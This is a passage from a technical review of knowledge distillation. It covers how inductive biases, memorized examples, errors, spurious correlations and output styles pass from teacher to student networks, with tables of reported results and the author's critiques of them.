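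Properties can still pass between architectures, especially when the student has few built-in assumptions. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, trained convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors, on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on rescaled and shifted ones. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs, without true labels.

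| Network | Teacher | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | none | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| MLP | none | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| MLP | another MLP | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| MLP | convolutional | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional | MLP | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The MLP gained much more from a convolutional teacher than from another MLP, so most of the gain came from the teacher's way of handling images. In the last row, the student failed to copy its teacher on shifted digits. The MLP teacher gets about 37% of them right and its convolutional student gets 97.6% right, so the two must disagree on at least about 60% of them. The student's own design determined how it handled shifted digits, because the teacher's outputs on ordinary digits barely constrained it.

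Abnar and colleagues found a similar effect in language when they tested whether networks could match a verb to its subject in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", where a nearer noun can mislead them. A transformer that reads from left to right was 96.4% accurate when it learned from the labels and 97.2% when it learned from an LSTM, which scored 97.7%. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) also reports a one-sided effect, in which convolutional teachers raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 74.6% to about 80.8%, while convolutional students gained little from any teacher. Measures of which image regions ResNet-34 students relied on also barely changed, whether the teacher was convolutional or a transformer.

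Matching a middle layer was a weak way to pass on color invariance, as the first table showed. The layers after the matched one can still process the teacher's features differently than the teacher does. When Ojha and colleagues matched layers closer to the output, the student's invariance increased. But in the colored-digit experiment, matching the middle layer gave the best student, with 97.1% accuracy, possibly because that network has only two more layers of weights after the matched one. Matching a middle layer also produced the VGG-11 student most vulnerable to its teacher's adversarial images, at 79.8%.

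Matching internal features has a further problem when the teacher and student have different architectures. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that a convolutional network's useful assumptions come from each output depending on a small neighborhood of the image, not from the numerical values of its features. A vision transformer can match those values without picking up this local structure, which a convolutional student has regardless of its teacher.

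### Soft labels that leak memorized examples

The traits covered so far all reflect patterns in the data, but networks also memorize individual examples. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether these pass to a student that never sees them. They used random inputs with random labels, which have no pattern to learn, so a teacher can fit them only by memorizing. They gave the student some of the memorized inputs, with the teacher's soft labels, and tested it on the rest.

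In one small example, a teacher memorized random points in 20 classes. A student trained on 60% of the points with their true labels got about 6% of the remaining points right, close to chance. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels instead got about 66% right.

The counting argument from the two-feature example explains the result for linear classifiers. A linear teacher with 1,600 features can memorize random yes-or-no labels for about 3,100 inputs. Suppose it has memorized about 2,000, and the student is trained on the teacher's outputs for four-fifths of them. That gives the student about 1,600 equations for 1,600 weights, enough to recover the teacher. The student can then label the remaining 400 inputs as accurately as the teacher does, and Behrens and Zdeborová measured an accuracy of at least 99% on them.

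In networks with one hidden layer, a student given a moderate amount of data fitted the soft labels individually and got some of the held-out labels right. With enough data, its accuracy on both seen and held-out examples jumped to 100% partway through training, as it switched to matching the teacher's whole function. Distilling GPT-2, a language model, also passed on some of the held-out labels, but never all of them. The teacher had memorized 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out ones right, where chance is 0.1%.

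The information passes through the small probabilities, as it did when Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize 3s without training on any. In the one-hidden-layer networks, the researchers removed every training example of one class, and the student still did well on that class. When they kept the examples but deleted that class's entries from the soft labels of all other classes, the student's accuracy on the class collapsed. Deleting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each soft label did serious damage to students that would otherwise have fully recovered the teacher.

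Temperature controls how much passes through the teacher's outputs. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible sums. They stopped some teachers early, after the teachers had memorized their training sums but before they had learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students recovered sums that the teacher had memorized but that were held out of the students' own training, and with enough data they recovered all of them. They also copied the teacher's failure to learn addition, doing no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost the same as true labels, and students with enough examples learned to add.

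These experiments use artificial data, which makes leakage easy to measure but probably larger than usual. There is also evidence of leakage in more ordinary settings. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to infer from student models whether particular examples had been in the teacher's training data. They found that distillation gives only limited privacy, and that such attacks can work without running the model on those examples.

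Other researchers found that distillation removes most of what a teacher has memorized. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* reports that distilled language models memorized less than half as much training data as models fine-tuned in the standard way. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo et al. (2026) found that when teachers had trained on the answers to a test, most of the resulting advantage did not reach their students. More of it did when the students' training data was less like the test. This fits the results on sketches and silhouettes, where the teacher's influence was easiest to see on images that the student's training had prepared it for least.

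## Inherited errors, biases and spurious correlations

A student trained on its teacher's outputs can learn the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the largest test of how much of each the student learns. They trained just over 4,000 networks, covering nine architectures and seven datasets of images, sounds and text, one of which is an altered copy of another. In most runs the student had the same architecture and initial weights as its teacher, and the temperature was 1. They compared each student with controls trained on labels and controls trained on uniform targets, and set the teacher weight, which is the share of the loss that comes from the teacher, to 10%, 50% or 90%.

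### How much passes above the controls

The table gives results for one teacher per task, in percent. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which a network's top answer differs from the teacher's. The distilled students in that column had a teacher weight of 90%. The accuracies are the best each method reached at any of the three weights.

| Task | Disagreement, label-trained control | Disagreement, distilled | Best accuracy, distilled | Best accuracy, uniform targets |
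|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 15.3 | 15.1 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, altered during training | 19.6 | 13.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Spoken commands | 14.4 | 11.4 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| City sounds | 19.2 | 18.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 24.6 | 18.2 | 58.3 | 57.8 |

Distillation reduced disagreement with the teacher by 1% to 31% relative to the control, depending mostly on how well the teacher had fitted its own training data. The ordinary teacher for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, classified 99.98% of its training images correctly with almost complete confidence. At a temperature of 1, its outputs on those images were nearly identical to the true labels, so the student could learn almost nothing more from them than from the labels. Random alterations to the training images lowered the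 teacher's training accuracy to 84% and raised its test accuracy from 60.5% to 63.9%. Its students then agreed with it much more closely.

The marginal results may therefore be largely due to the temperature, which Hinton and colleagues raised to avoid this problem. Mason-Williams and colleagues tried higher temperatures only on ImageNet and Shakespeare, where the teachers were already uncertain, and found that less transferred from teacher to student. Their printed loss also lacks the usual T² factor, though a later passage refers to it. Omitting that factor would by itself weaken the teacher's signal at higher temperatures.

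Uniform targets gave the best accuracy on five of the six tasks, by 0.2 to 1.3 points, but they worked only when given a small weight. With 90% of the weight on them, accuracy on the altered photographs fell to 40.0%. In these runs the teacher was about as accurate as the student would have been alone, so the student had little to gain from it. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student distilled from a larger ResNet-50 teacher with 80.9% accuracy reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for uniform targets and 68.0% for the true labels alone.

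### More agreement on the teacher's mistakes

Where distillation transferred a substantial amount from teacher to student, it raised their agreement more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. On TinyImageNet, at a teacher weight of 90%, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's errors by about 0.2 points with an ordinary teacher and about 12 points with a teacher trained on altered images. On Shakespeare, agreement rose by as much as 10 points on errors and just over 2 on correct answers.

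Larger students picked up more of the teacher's correct answers and more of its errors, but the gain on errors grew faster. When the researchers widened a student trained on Shakespeare from a tenth of its teacher's width to the full width, its gain on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and its gain on errors more than 5 times. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 shrank both gains for a half-width student, from 1.85 to 0.11 points on correct answers and from 6.32 to 2.20 on errors. Students trained to match the teacher's inner layers instead of its outputs also gained more on errors than on correct answers. One exception was a VGG-19 on ordinary TinyImageNet, which gained more on correct answers, but by less than half a point.

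The Shakespeare models predict the next character of text in a play. Several characters could often reasonably come next, so even the best possible predictor would often be wrong. An error therefore means less for these models than for image classifiers, and some of their extra agreement on errors is agreement on sensible guesses.

A separate experiment avoids this problem by planting a specific error. The researchers changed every "the" to "tha" in the teacher's training text, then counted each network's completions of prompts ending in "th".

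| Network | Completions to "tha" | Completions to "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained on the altered text | 454 | 285 |
| Label-trained control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, teacher weight 10% | 106 | 676 |
| Student, teacher weight 50% | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher weight 90% | 436 | 344 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues write that "tha" never occurs naturally in the text, but "that" and "than" begin with it, which presumably explains the control's 106. The student with the highest teacher weight learned nearly all of the planted error, and the one with the lowest learned none. This is the study's clearest evidence that distillation can transmit a particular mistake, since no network would learn that error from ordinary Shakespeare.

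### The gradient account

Mason-Williams and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the distillation loss. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on the student's logit for class *k* is

pₖ − (1 − w) · yₖ − w · tₖ

where pₖ is the student's probability, tₖ the teacher's, w the teacher weight, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Training raises the logit whenever this quantity is negative. For a wrong class it reduces to pₖ − w · tₖ, so the student gets pushed toward a wrong class whenever its probability there is below w times the teacher's. Uniform targets push equally toward every wrong class and so carry nothing specific to the teacher.

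Compared with training on the labels, the teacher adds only probability on wrong classes. This explains well why a teacher that fits its training data perfectly passes on almost nothing, but not why students' agreement with the teacher on new inputs rises more where the teacher is wrong. Probabilities on wrong classes can carry useful knowledge as well as mistakes. Hinton and colleagues' student learned from them to recognize 3s without having seen any.

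The loss for a training example is lowest when the student's distribution equals (1 − w) · y + w · t, the blend of the true label y and the teacher's distribution t. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the true class 0.4. At a teacher weight of 90%, the blend gives the wrong class 0.54, so a student that fits it repeats the mistake. At 50%, the wrong class gets only 0.30. The true class always gets at least half the probability at that weight, so a student that fitted its targets exactly would never repeat a teacher's training mistake. Yet students trained at 50% on the altered photographs still moved toward their teacher, with disagreement falling from 19.6% to 15.4%. They must have learned much of the resemblance from the finer structure of the soft labels rather than by copying individual wrong answers. The researchers present the gradient account as consistent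 with their findings and don't argue that error transfer is unavoidable.

### Room to grow

Part of the asymmetry may arise because the controls already match most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves distillation less room to increase agreement there than on errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues' figures for the altered photographs allow a rough estimate of that room. The teacher got 63.9% of test images right, the label-trained control got 64.0% right, and the two disagreed on 19.6%. The control must therefore have agreed with the teacher on at least 85% of the images the teacher got right, and on between 46% and 73% of those it got wrong. This left room for distillation to raise agreement by at most 15 points on correct answers, compared with 27 to 54 points on errors.

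Distillation cut total disagreement with the teacher by 6.0 points. If agreement rose by 12 points on the images the teacher got wrong, it must have risen by about 2.6 points on those the teacher got right, because 0.639 × 2.6 + 0.361 × 12 is about 6.0. Those gains would remove at least 17% of the control's disagreement with the teacher on the images the teacher got right, and between 22% and 44% on the images it got wrong. The two shares would be equal, at about 31%, if the control agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of the images the teacher got right.

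Distillation closed more of the gap on errors only if the control gave the teacher's wrong answer, out of 199 wrong classes, on more than about 72% of the images that both got wrong. That is possible for two networks with the same starting weights and training set, but 72% is high. Kim and colleagues' language models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time with only three wrong options. Headroom could well account for the whole asymmetry on this task, though the student still repeats the extra errors.

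### Particle jets, where distillation removes more mistakes than it adds

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, counted the individual mistakes of classifiers that pick out which jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, come from top quarks. They distilled six teachers into five students of about 200,000 weights each, roughly a tenth the size of most of the teachers. They trained on 1.2 million jets at a temperature of 2, with the teacher's outputs given 70% of the weight in the training loss. Distillation lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average.

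They then set each network's threshold to accept half of the real top jets and counted the background jets it wrongly accepted. The table shows the counts for one student, a plain transformer, with three of the teachers.

| Teacher | Accepted where the teacher is right, student alone | Same, distilled | Accepted where the teacher is wrong, student alone | Same, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT (weakest) | 185 | 87 | 329 | 372 |
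| L-GATr | 248 | 77 | 266 | 299 |
| ParT with pretraining (strongest) | 303 | 100 | 211 | 235 |

All 30 students repeated more of their teacher's mistakes than they did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did, so the extra mistakes came from that particular teacher. But every student also lost more mistakes than it gained. With the strongest teacher, the transformer lost 203 and gained 24. The LorentzNet student with the weakest teacher had the narrowest margin, losing 102 and gaining 67.

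Mason-Williams and colleagues' definition would still class the transformer's result as transfer skewed toward errors. The test set has about 200,000 background jets, and the strongest teacher wrongly accepts about 310 of them. Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by about 8 percentage points on those 310 jets and by 0.1 points on the rest. But it removed two-thirds of the student's disagreements where the teacher was right, and only about a quarter where the teacher was wrong. Comparing percentage-point gains can therefore make a much-improved student look bad, because the teacher is right far more often than it is wrong.

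Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the jets by the probability the strongest teacher gave to the true class. Distillation helped almost everywhere except on the tenth of top jets where that probability was lowest. The teacher mistook about half of these for background. On these jets, the student trained alone did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled the student toward the teacher's errors. Part of the student's advantage comes from selection, because choosing jets that one network classifies poorly makes other networks look better by comparison. The pull toward the teacher's errors is still a practical concern for anyone whose hardest cases matter most.

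The studies agree that small students copy less from their teachers. A transformer of about 1,200 weights was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it, and the narrowest Shakespeare students inherited the fewest errors.

### Uneven accuracy across classes and groups

Inherited errors do more harm when they fall mainly on one kind of input. A student can end up with such a bias in several ways. It inherits the bias if the teacher has it and a network trained on the same data without the teacher doesn't. It amplifies the teacher's bias if its own is larger. It loses a correction if developers removed a bias from the teacher but the student relearns it from the data.

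Ojha and colleagues tested whether a student inherits its teacher's bias, using FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by race and gender. They trained a teacher to recognize gender on a subset whose racial mix made it less accurate for some races. The student's training images came from a different subset, chosen so that a network trained on it would be about equally accurate for every race. The student met that goal when trained alone, but when it was distilled from the teacher on the same images, its accuracy became uneven across races, as the teacher's was.

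In *Teacher's Pet* (2021), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on certain classes, such as those with few training examples. They traced the losses to teacher errors that the student amplified, which fits Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that students exaggerate their teachers' low confidence. Reducing the teacher's influence on classes where it was less reliable kept the gain in average accuracy and also improved accuracy on the weaker classes.

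### Debiased teachers with biased students

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct. Waterbirds, a standard test, contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on a background that doesn't match its type, so a network can do well in training by using the background alone. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it does worst.

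Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, took teachers that had been trained to do well on every group, using labels that mark the spurious feature, and distilled them into smaller students on the original biased data. The other three tests were classifying hair color in celebrity photographs (CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender), detecting toxic comments (CivilComments, where it is mentions of demographic identity), and classifying the logical relation between two sentences (MultiNLI, where it is words like "never"). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

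| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, true labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, debiased without a teacher | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Distilled, half the weight on true labels | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Distilled, teacher's outputs only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Last layer transplanted | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
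| Last layer transplanted, data reweighted | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Students trained with half the weight on the true labels lost much of their teachers' correction, and the labels caused a large part of that loss. When Lee and Lee removed the labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA, so the teacher's outputs carried most of the correction. The remaining gap on MultiNLI comes mainly from the student failing to learn much of the task itself, not from bias. It averaged 57.3% across all test sentences, compared with the teacher's 80.3%.

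It is less clear whether distilling from a debiased teacher works better than debiasing the student directly. In Lee and Lee's results, students that learned only from the teacher's outputs did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and worse on the other two datasets. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested this with eight debiasing methods and networks of several sizes, on images and text. Students trained with a debiasing method did better on ordinary test data when they also had a teacher. On test data where the spurious feature misleads, having a teacher usually changed the score by no more than one point in either direction.

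The students were also more biased than their teachers, and agreed with them much less on misleading test data than on ordinary test data. A bigger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest students, one step up in teacher size increased the gap between ordinary and misleading test accuracy from 6.5 to 8.1 points. However, most students were smaller than their teachers, and small networks tend to rely more on spurious features anyway, so a comparison with same-sized students trained alone better shows the effect of distillation. The differences in that comparison were small.

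### Remedies

Lee and Lee's main remedy is to give the student a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, which turns the final internal features into class scores. If the two networks differ in width, a small added layer adjusts for it. The rest of the student then learns to reproduce the teacher's features. They chose this because earlier researchers had found that retraining only the last layer can remove much of a network's reliance on spurious features. By itself, copying the layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.4% to 89.0% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 84.9% to 71.4%.

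On Waterbirds, the transplant was not enough without reweighting. Lee and Lee trained a separate network in the ordinary way, noted which training images it got wrong, and made those count 50 times as much in the student's training. Images with misleading backgrounds are much more common among these errors than in the whole training set. Reweighting without the transplant gave 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, nearly as good as the two together, so it accounted for most of the improvement on images. The weighting factor matters a great deal. With the transplant, a factor of 5 gave only 76.6% on Waterbirds, and finding the right value requires some validation images with group labels.

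They also distilled on unrelated ImageNet photographs, where the bird-and-background correlation shouldn't exist. The student learned the teacher's features from those pictures alone and reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA, with no group labels beyond those used to train the teacher. On Waterbirds, that was slightly better than debiasing the student directly.

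Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, find the images to reweight without training a separate network. They attach a small classifier to one of the student's early layers. Networks tend to pick up simple features like backgrounds early on, so this early readout is often wrong, and confidently so, when the background misleads. After one pass through the data it misclassified nearly all the minority images, but only 10% to 20% of the images it got wrong were minority ones. Confidence helps to separate them, so each image the readout gets wrong counts in the distillation loss with weight

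exp(β · mᵅ)

where m is the gap between the readout's two highest probabilities, and α and β are settings the researchers tune. With β = 4 and α = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 7.4 and a gap of 1 gives 54.6. Images the readout gets right keep a weight of 1. The researchers retrain the readout after every pass through the data, so the weights change as the student does.

The students roughly matched their teachers' worst-group accuracy, scoring 89.8% on Waterbirds (teacher 91.4%), 89.6% on CelebA (90.0%), 78.3% on CivilComments (76.7%) and 78.9% on MultiNLI (77.7%). Their advantage over transplanting is less certain. Most of Tiwari and colleagues' comparison figures are identical to Lee and Lee's, down to the error margins, even though the two papers used different teachers, so Tiwari and colleagues apparently reused the older results. They also report 77.9% for transplanting on MultiNLI,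 while Lee and Lee's own table has 70.2%.

Cheng and colleagues judged three other remedies by how far students' reliance on spurious features differed from their teachers'. The difference was 12.7 points with ordinary distillation, 8.2 with better training data (filtered or balanced across groups), 9.9 with distillation in steps through networks of intermediate size, and 11.5 when the student started from the teacher's weights. The sizes of these effects are doubtful. Reliance is defined as accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on misleading data, and the reported differences in those two accuracies are 5.1 and 7.3 points. Together they could produce a difference of at most 12.4, less than the reported 12.7, so the averages probably cover different sets of runs. The ranking is still plausible, because Lee and Lee also gained most on images by changing what the student saw or how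 much each image counted.

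## Agreement between teacher and student language models

Agreement is easy to count when both networks choose from a short list of labels. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and there are too many possible answers to compare two models' probabilities for all of them. If a student picks its teacher's next token 99% of the time, and its misses fall at random, the two will write the same 200-token answer only about 13% of the time. After the first miss they are continuing different texts, so a token-by-token comparison is no longer meaningful. Researchers therefore have to decide whose text to use when they match a student to its teacher.

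### Three losses

Let cₜ be the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of an answer, and yₜ the next token. As before, p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Training on sampled text uses answers the teacher has written:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

Training on next-token distributions compares all the probabilities at each position of a text fixed in advance, which may come from the teacher or from a dataset:

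L = Σₜ KL(p(· | cₜ) ‖ q(· | cₜ))

On-policy distillation makes the comparison on the student's own text:

L = Σₜ KL(q(· | cₜ) ‖ p(· | cₜ))

Training on sampled text is the only option for someone who can buy a company's answers but can't see its model's probabilities. The other two losses differ in which model generates the text and in the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL is KL(teacher ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher). Papers often derive the use of on-policy text, which the student generates, together with reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that a developer can choose them separately.

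### A teacher with two peaks

Suppose a teacher predicts the star rating of a film that people either love or hate. The student has only one adjustable number, *a*, and gives *j* stars a probability proportional to exp(a · j), so its distribution can favor high ratings or low ones but can't peak at both. The table shows the best student under each divergence.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
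|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Best student, forward KL | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Best student, reverse KL | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 6.42 | 0.71 |

Forward KL weights each rating by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives one-star ratings almost no probability. The student minimizes this loss by spreading out, even though that puts 60% of its probability on ratings the teacher almost never gives. Reverse KL weights each rating by the student's own probability, so it penalizes missing a peak only a little and putting probability between the peaks a lot. The student therefore concentrates on one peak. Five stars and one star are equally good solutions here, and the starting value of *a* determines which one the student reaches.

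A student that could represent both peaks would reach zero on both forward and reverse KL, so the choice between them matters only when the student falls short. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL because forward KL makes a small model produce text its teacher would hardly ever write. It calls students trained with reverse KL more faithful, but the five-star student leaves out half of what its teacher would say.

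Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Zucchet and Linderman prove that, at a local optimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. The flat student satisfies this exactly, since 1.609 = 0.875 + 0.734. They also distilled three of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion weights. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the choice of KL. Each setting was run only once, but the effects had the same sign for all three teachers.

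*ResOPD* (2026) scores students by how improbable their text is under the teacher, and reports that this score fell from 0.46 to 0.36 nats per token, so the teacher's typical probability for a token the student wrote rose from about 63% to 70%. The five-star student scores 0.84 on this measure, while an exact copy of the teacher scores 0.87. A student that has narrowed onto its teacher's most likely answers can therefore score lower while being a worse copy.

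### Accuracy and agreement in Qwen and Llama students

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models on 19 tasks. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion weights and the teachers 3 to 14 billion. The distillation methods were sampled text, reverse KL, and a mixed method that trains partly on the student's own text with a divergence intermediate between forward and reverse KL. As controls, they fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of math problems and eight of commonsense questions.

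| Student | Math, control | Math, best distilled | Commonsense, control | Commonsense, best distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 52.8 | 63.2 | 52.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67.5 | 74.9 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 71.5 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 77.8 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 42.0 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 60.7 |

The smallest students gained 8 to 13 points and the largest almost nothing. These are the best results over every teacher and method tried, so they overstate the typical gain from distillation. For the smallest Qwen student on math, the best gain was 10.4 points, but the average over all nine combinations of teacher and method was 6.6. Some runs also failed badly. One 3-billion-parameter student scored 11.7% on a four-option commonsense test where its control scored 81.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the student had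 probably stopped giving answers in the expected format.

The researchers then computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between performance and top-1 agreement. On the math tasks, all six correlations were negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, and two were statistically significant. On the commonsense tasks, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. The researchers concluded that effective students deviate from their teachers' answers instead of mimicking them.

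The negative correlation between agreement and performance would be surprising if "performance" meant accuracy, since error rates limit agreement. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the error rates imply that the smallest Qwen student trained on sampled text had at most 90% agreement with its 14-billion-parameter teacher, while the 7-billion-parameter student had at least 93%. "Performance" almost certainly means the gain from distillation, because the paper also reports a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size on math, although larger students were more accurate. Small students gained the most and, being less accurate, tended to agree least with the teacher. That alone would produce a negative correlation, so the result doesn't show that copying a teacher closely makes a student worse.

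Comparing agreement with the control is more informative. Distillation from the 14-billion-parameter teacher raised the smallest Qwen student's agreement from 73.7% to 84.7% on MultiArith. The student's accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points, depending on the method, which could explain the whole increase in agreement. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, agreement rose by 10 points but accuracy by only 4 to 9, so the student probably also copied something specific to its teacher.

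### What word overlap can't show

Two models can reach the same answer by different steps. Ramesh and colleagues compared the steps using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases two texts share. Distillation raised the BLEU score between the smallest Qwen student and the 14-billion-parameter teacher from 47.3 to 51.4 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The students' gains had almost no correlation with BLEU on any math task, which the researchers take as a sign that distillation may not preserve the teacher's reasoning.

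BLEU, which measures word overlap, is too crude to show whether a student's solution agrees with its teacher's. In one of the researchers' examples, the student writes 37 where the problem has 33, and in another it works out 28 × 4 as 56. Both solutions are wrong but score high because nearly all the words match. In a third, the student gets the right answer by different steps and scores low. The researchers found a correlation of 0.97 between BLEU and the similarity of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but a single wrong digit barely changes an embedding either. Similar wording also doesn't show that two networks compute an answer in the same way internally.

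Interpreting the score also requires a baseline and an upper limit. The control scored 47.3, probably because the teacher and student were fine-tuned on the same worked solutions written by ChatGPT. A model that samples its answers doesn't repeat itself word for word, so even a perfect copy would score below 100.

### From style to reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. They compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's, and measured a ceiling for this agreement by comparing ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own.

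| Compared with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Language models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT were almost as close to it in style as ChatGPT's own answers were to each other, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators' knowledge didn't improve. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts, fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions raised the model's score to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model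 learned in pre-training, its first and largest stage of training. Students can inherit both good and bad traits from their teachers, and these imitators also picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining harmful requests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares the Qwen students with models trained on s1K, a much smaller set of carefully chosen reasoning examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on AIME, a hard American school contest.

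| Student size | MATH, s1K | MATH, R1 samples | AIME, s1K | AIME, R1 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32 billion | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

The AIME scores come from about 30 problems, and the two groups of students started from different versions of Qwen, so the exact gaps between scores mean little. Still, training on text alone clearly made the students much more capable, which Gudibande and colleagues had thought would take an enormous and more varied dataset.

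The students may still be learning a way of working more than knowledge. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on reasoning with wrong content hurt students little, but that the structure of the reasoning was critical. Reflecting, backtracking and checking are also a style, but they make answers more accurate. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the origin of distilled models' reasoning steps and finds that some steps on unseen problems do come from the teacher. Accuracy scores don't measure how often these students repeat R1's mistakes.

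### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

Even when a teacher would give several different answers to a question, the student usually trains on only one of them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) examines how this affects the student. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They trained ten students from the same starting weights at each of several teacher temperatures, and compared answers by the similarity of their embeddings.

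The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's, which Cui and Pei attribute to training on a single sample per question. This result is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's identity, although the identity seems to predict the opposite because training on text is a form of forward KL. The identity compares the student with the data it trained on, and a dataset with one answer per question has almost no variety.

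Cui and Pei did not find the narrowing in a second experiment, in which they trained 20 students on identical teacher answers and sampled 20 responses from each model. These students varied slightly more than the teacher, by an amount Cui and Pei call negligible. The narrowing may therefore depend on the setup. The teacher and student models are also tiny by current standards.

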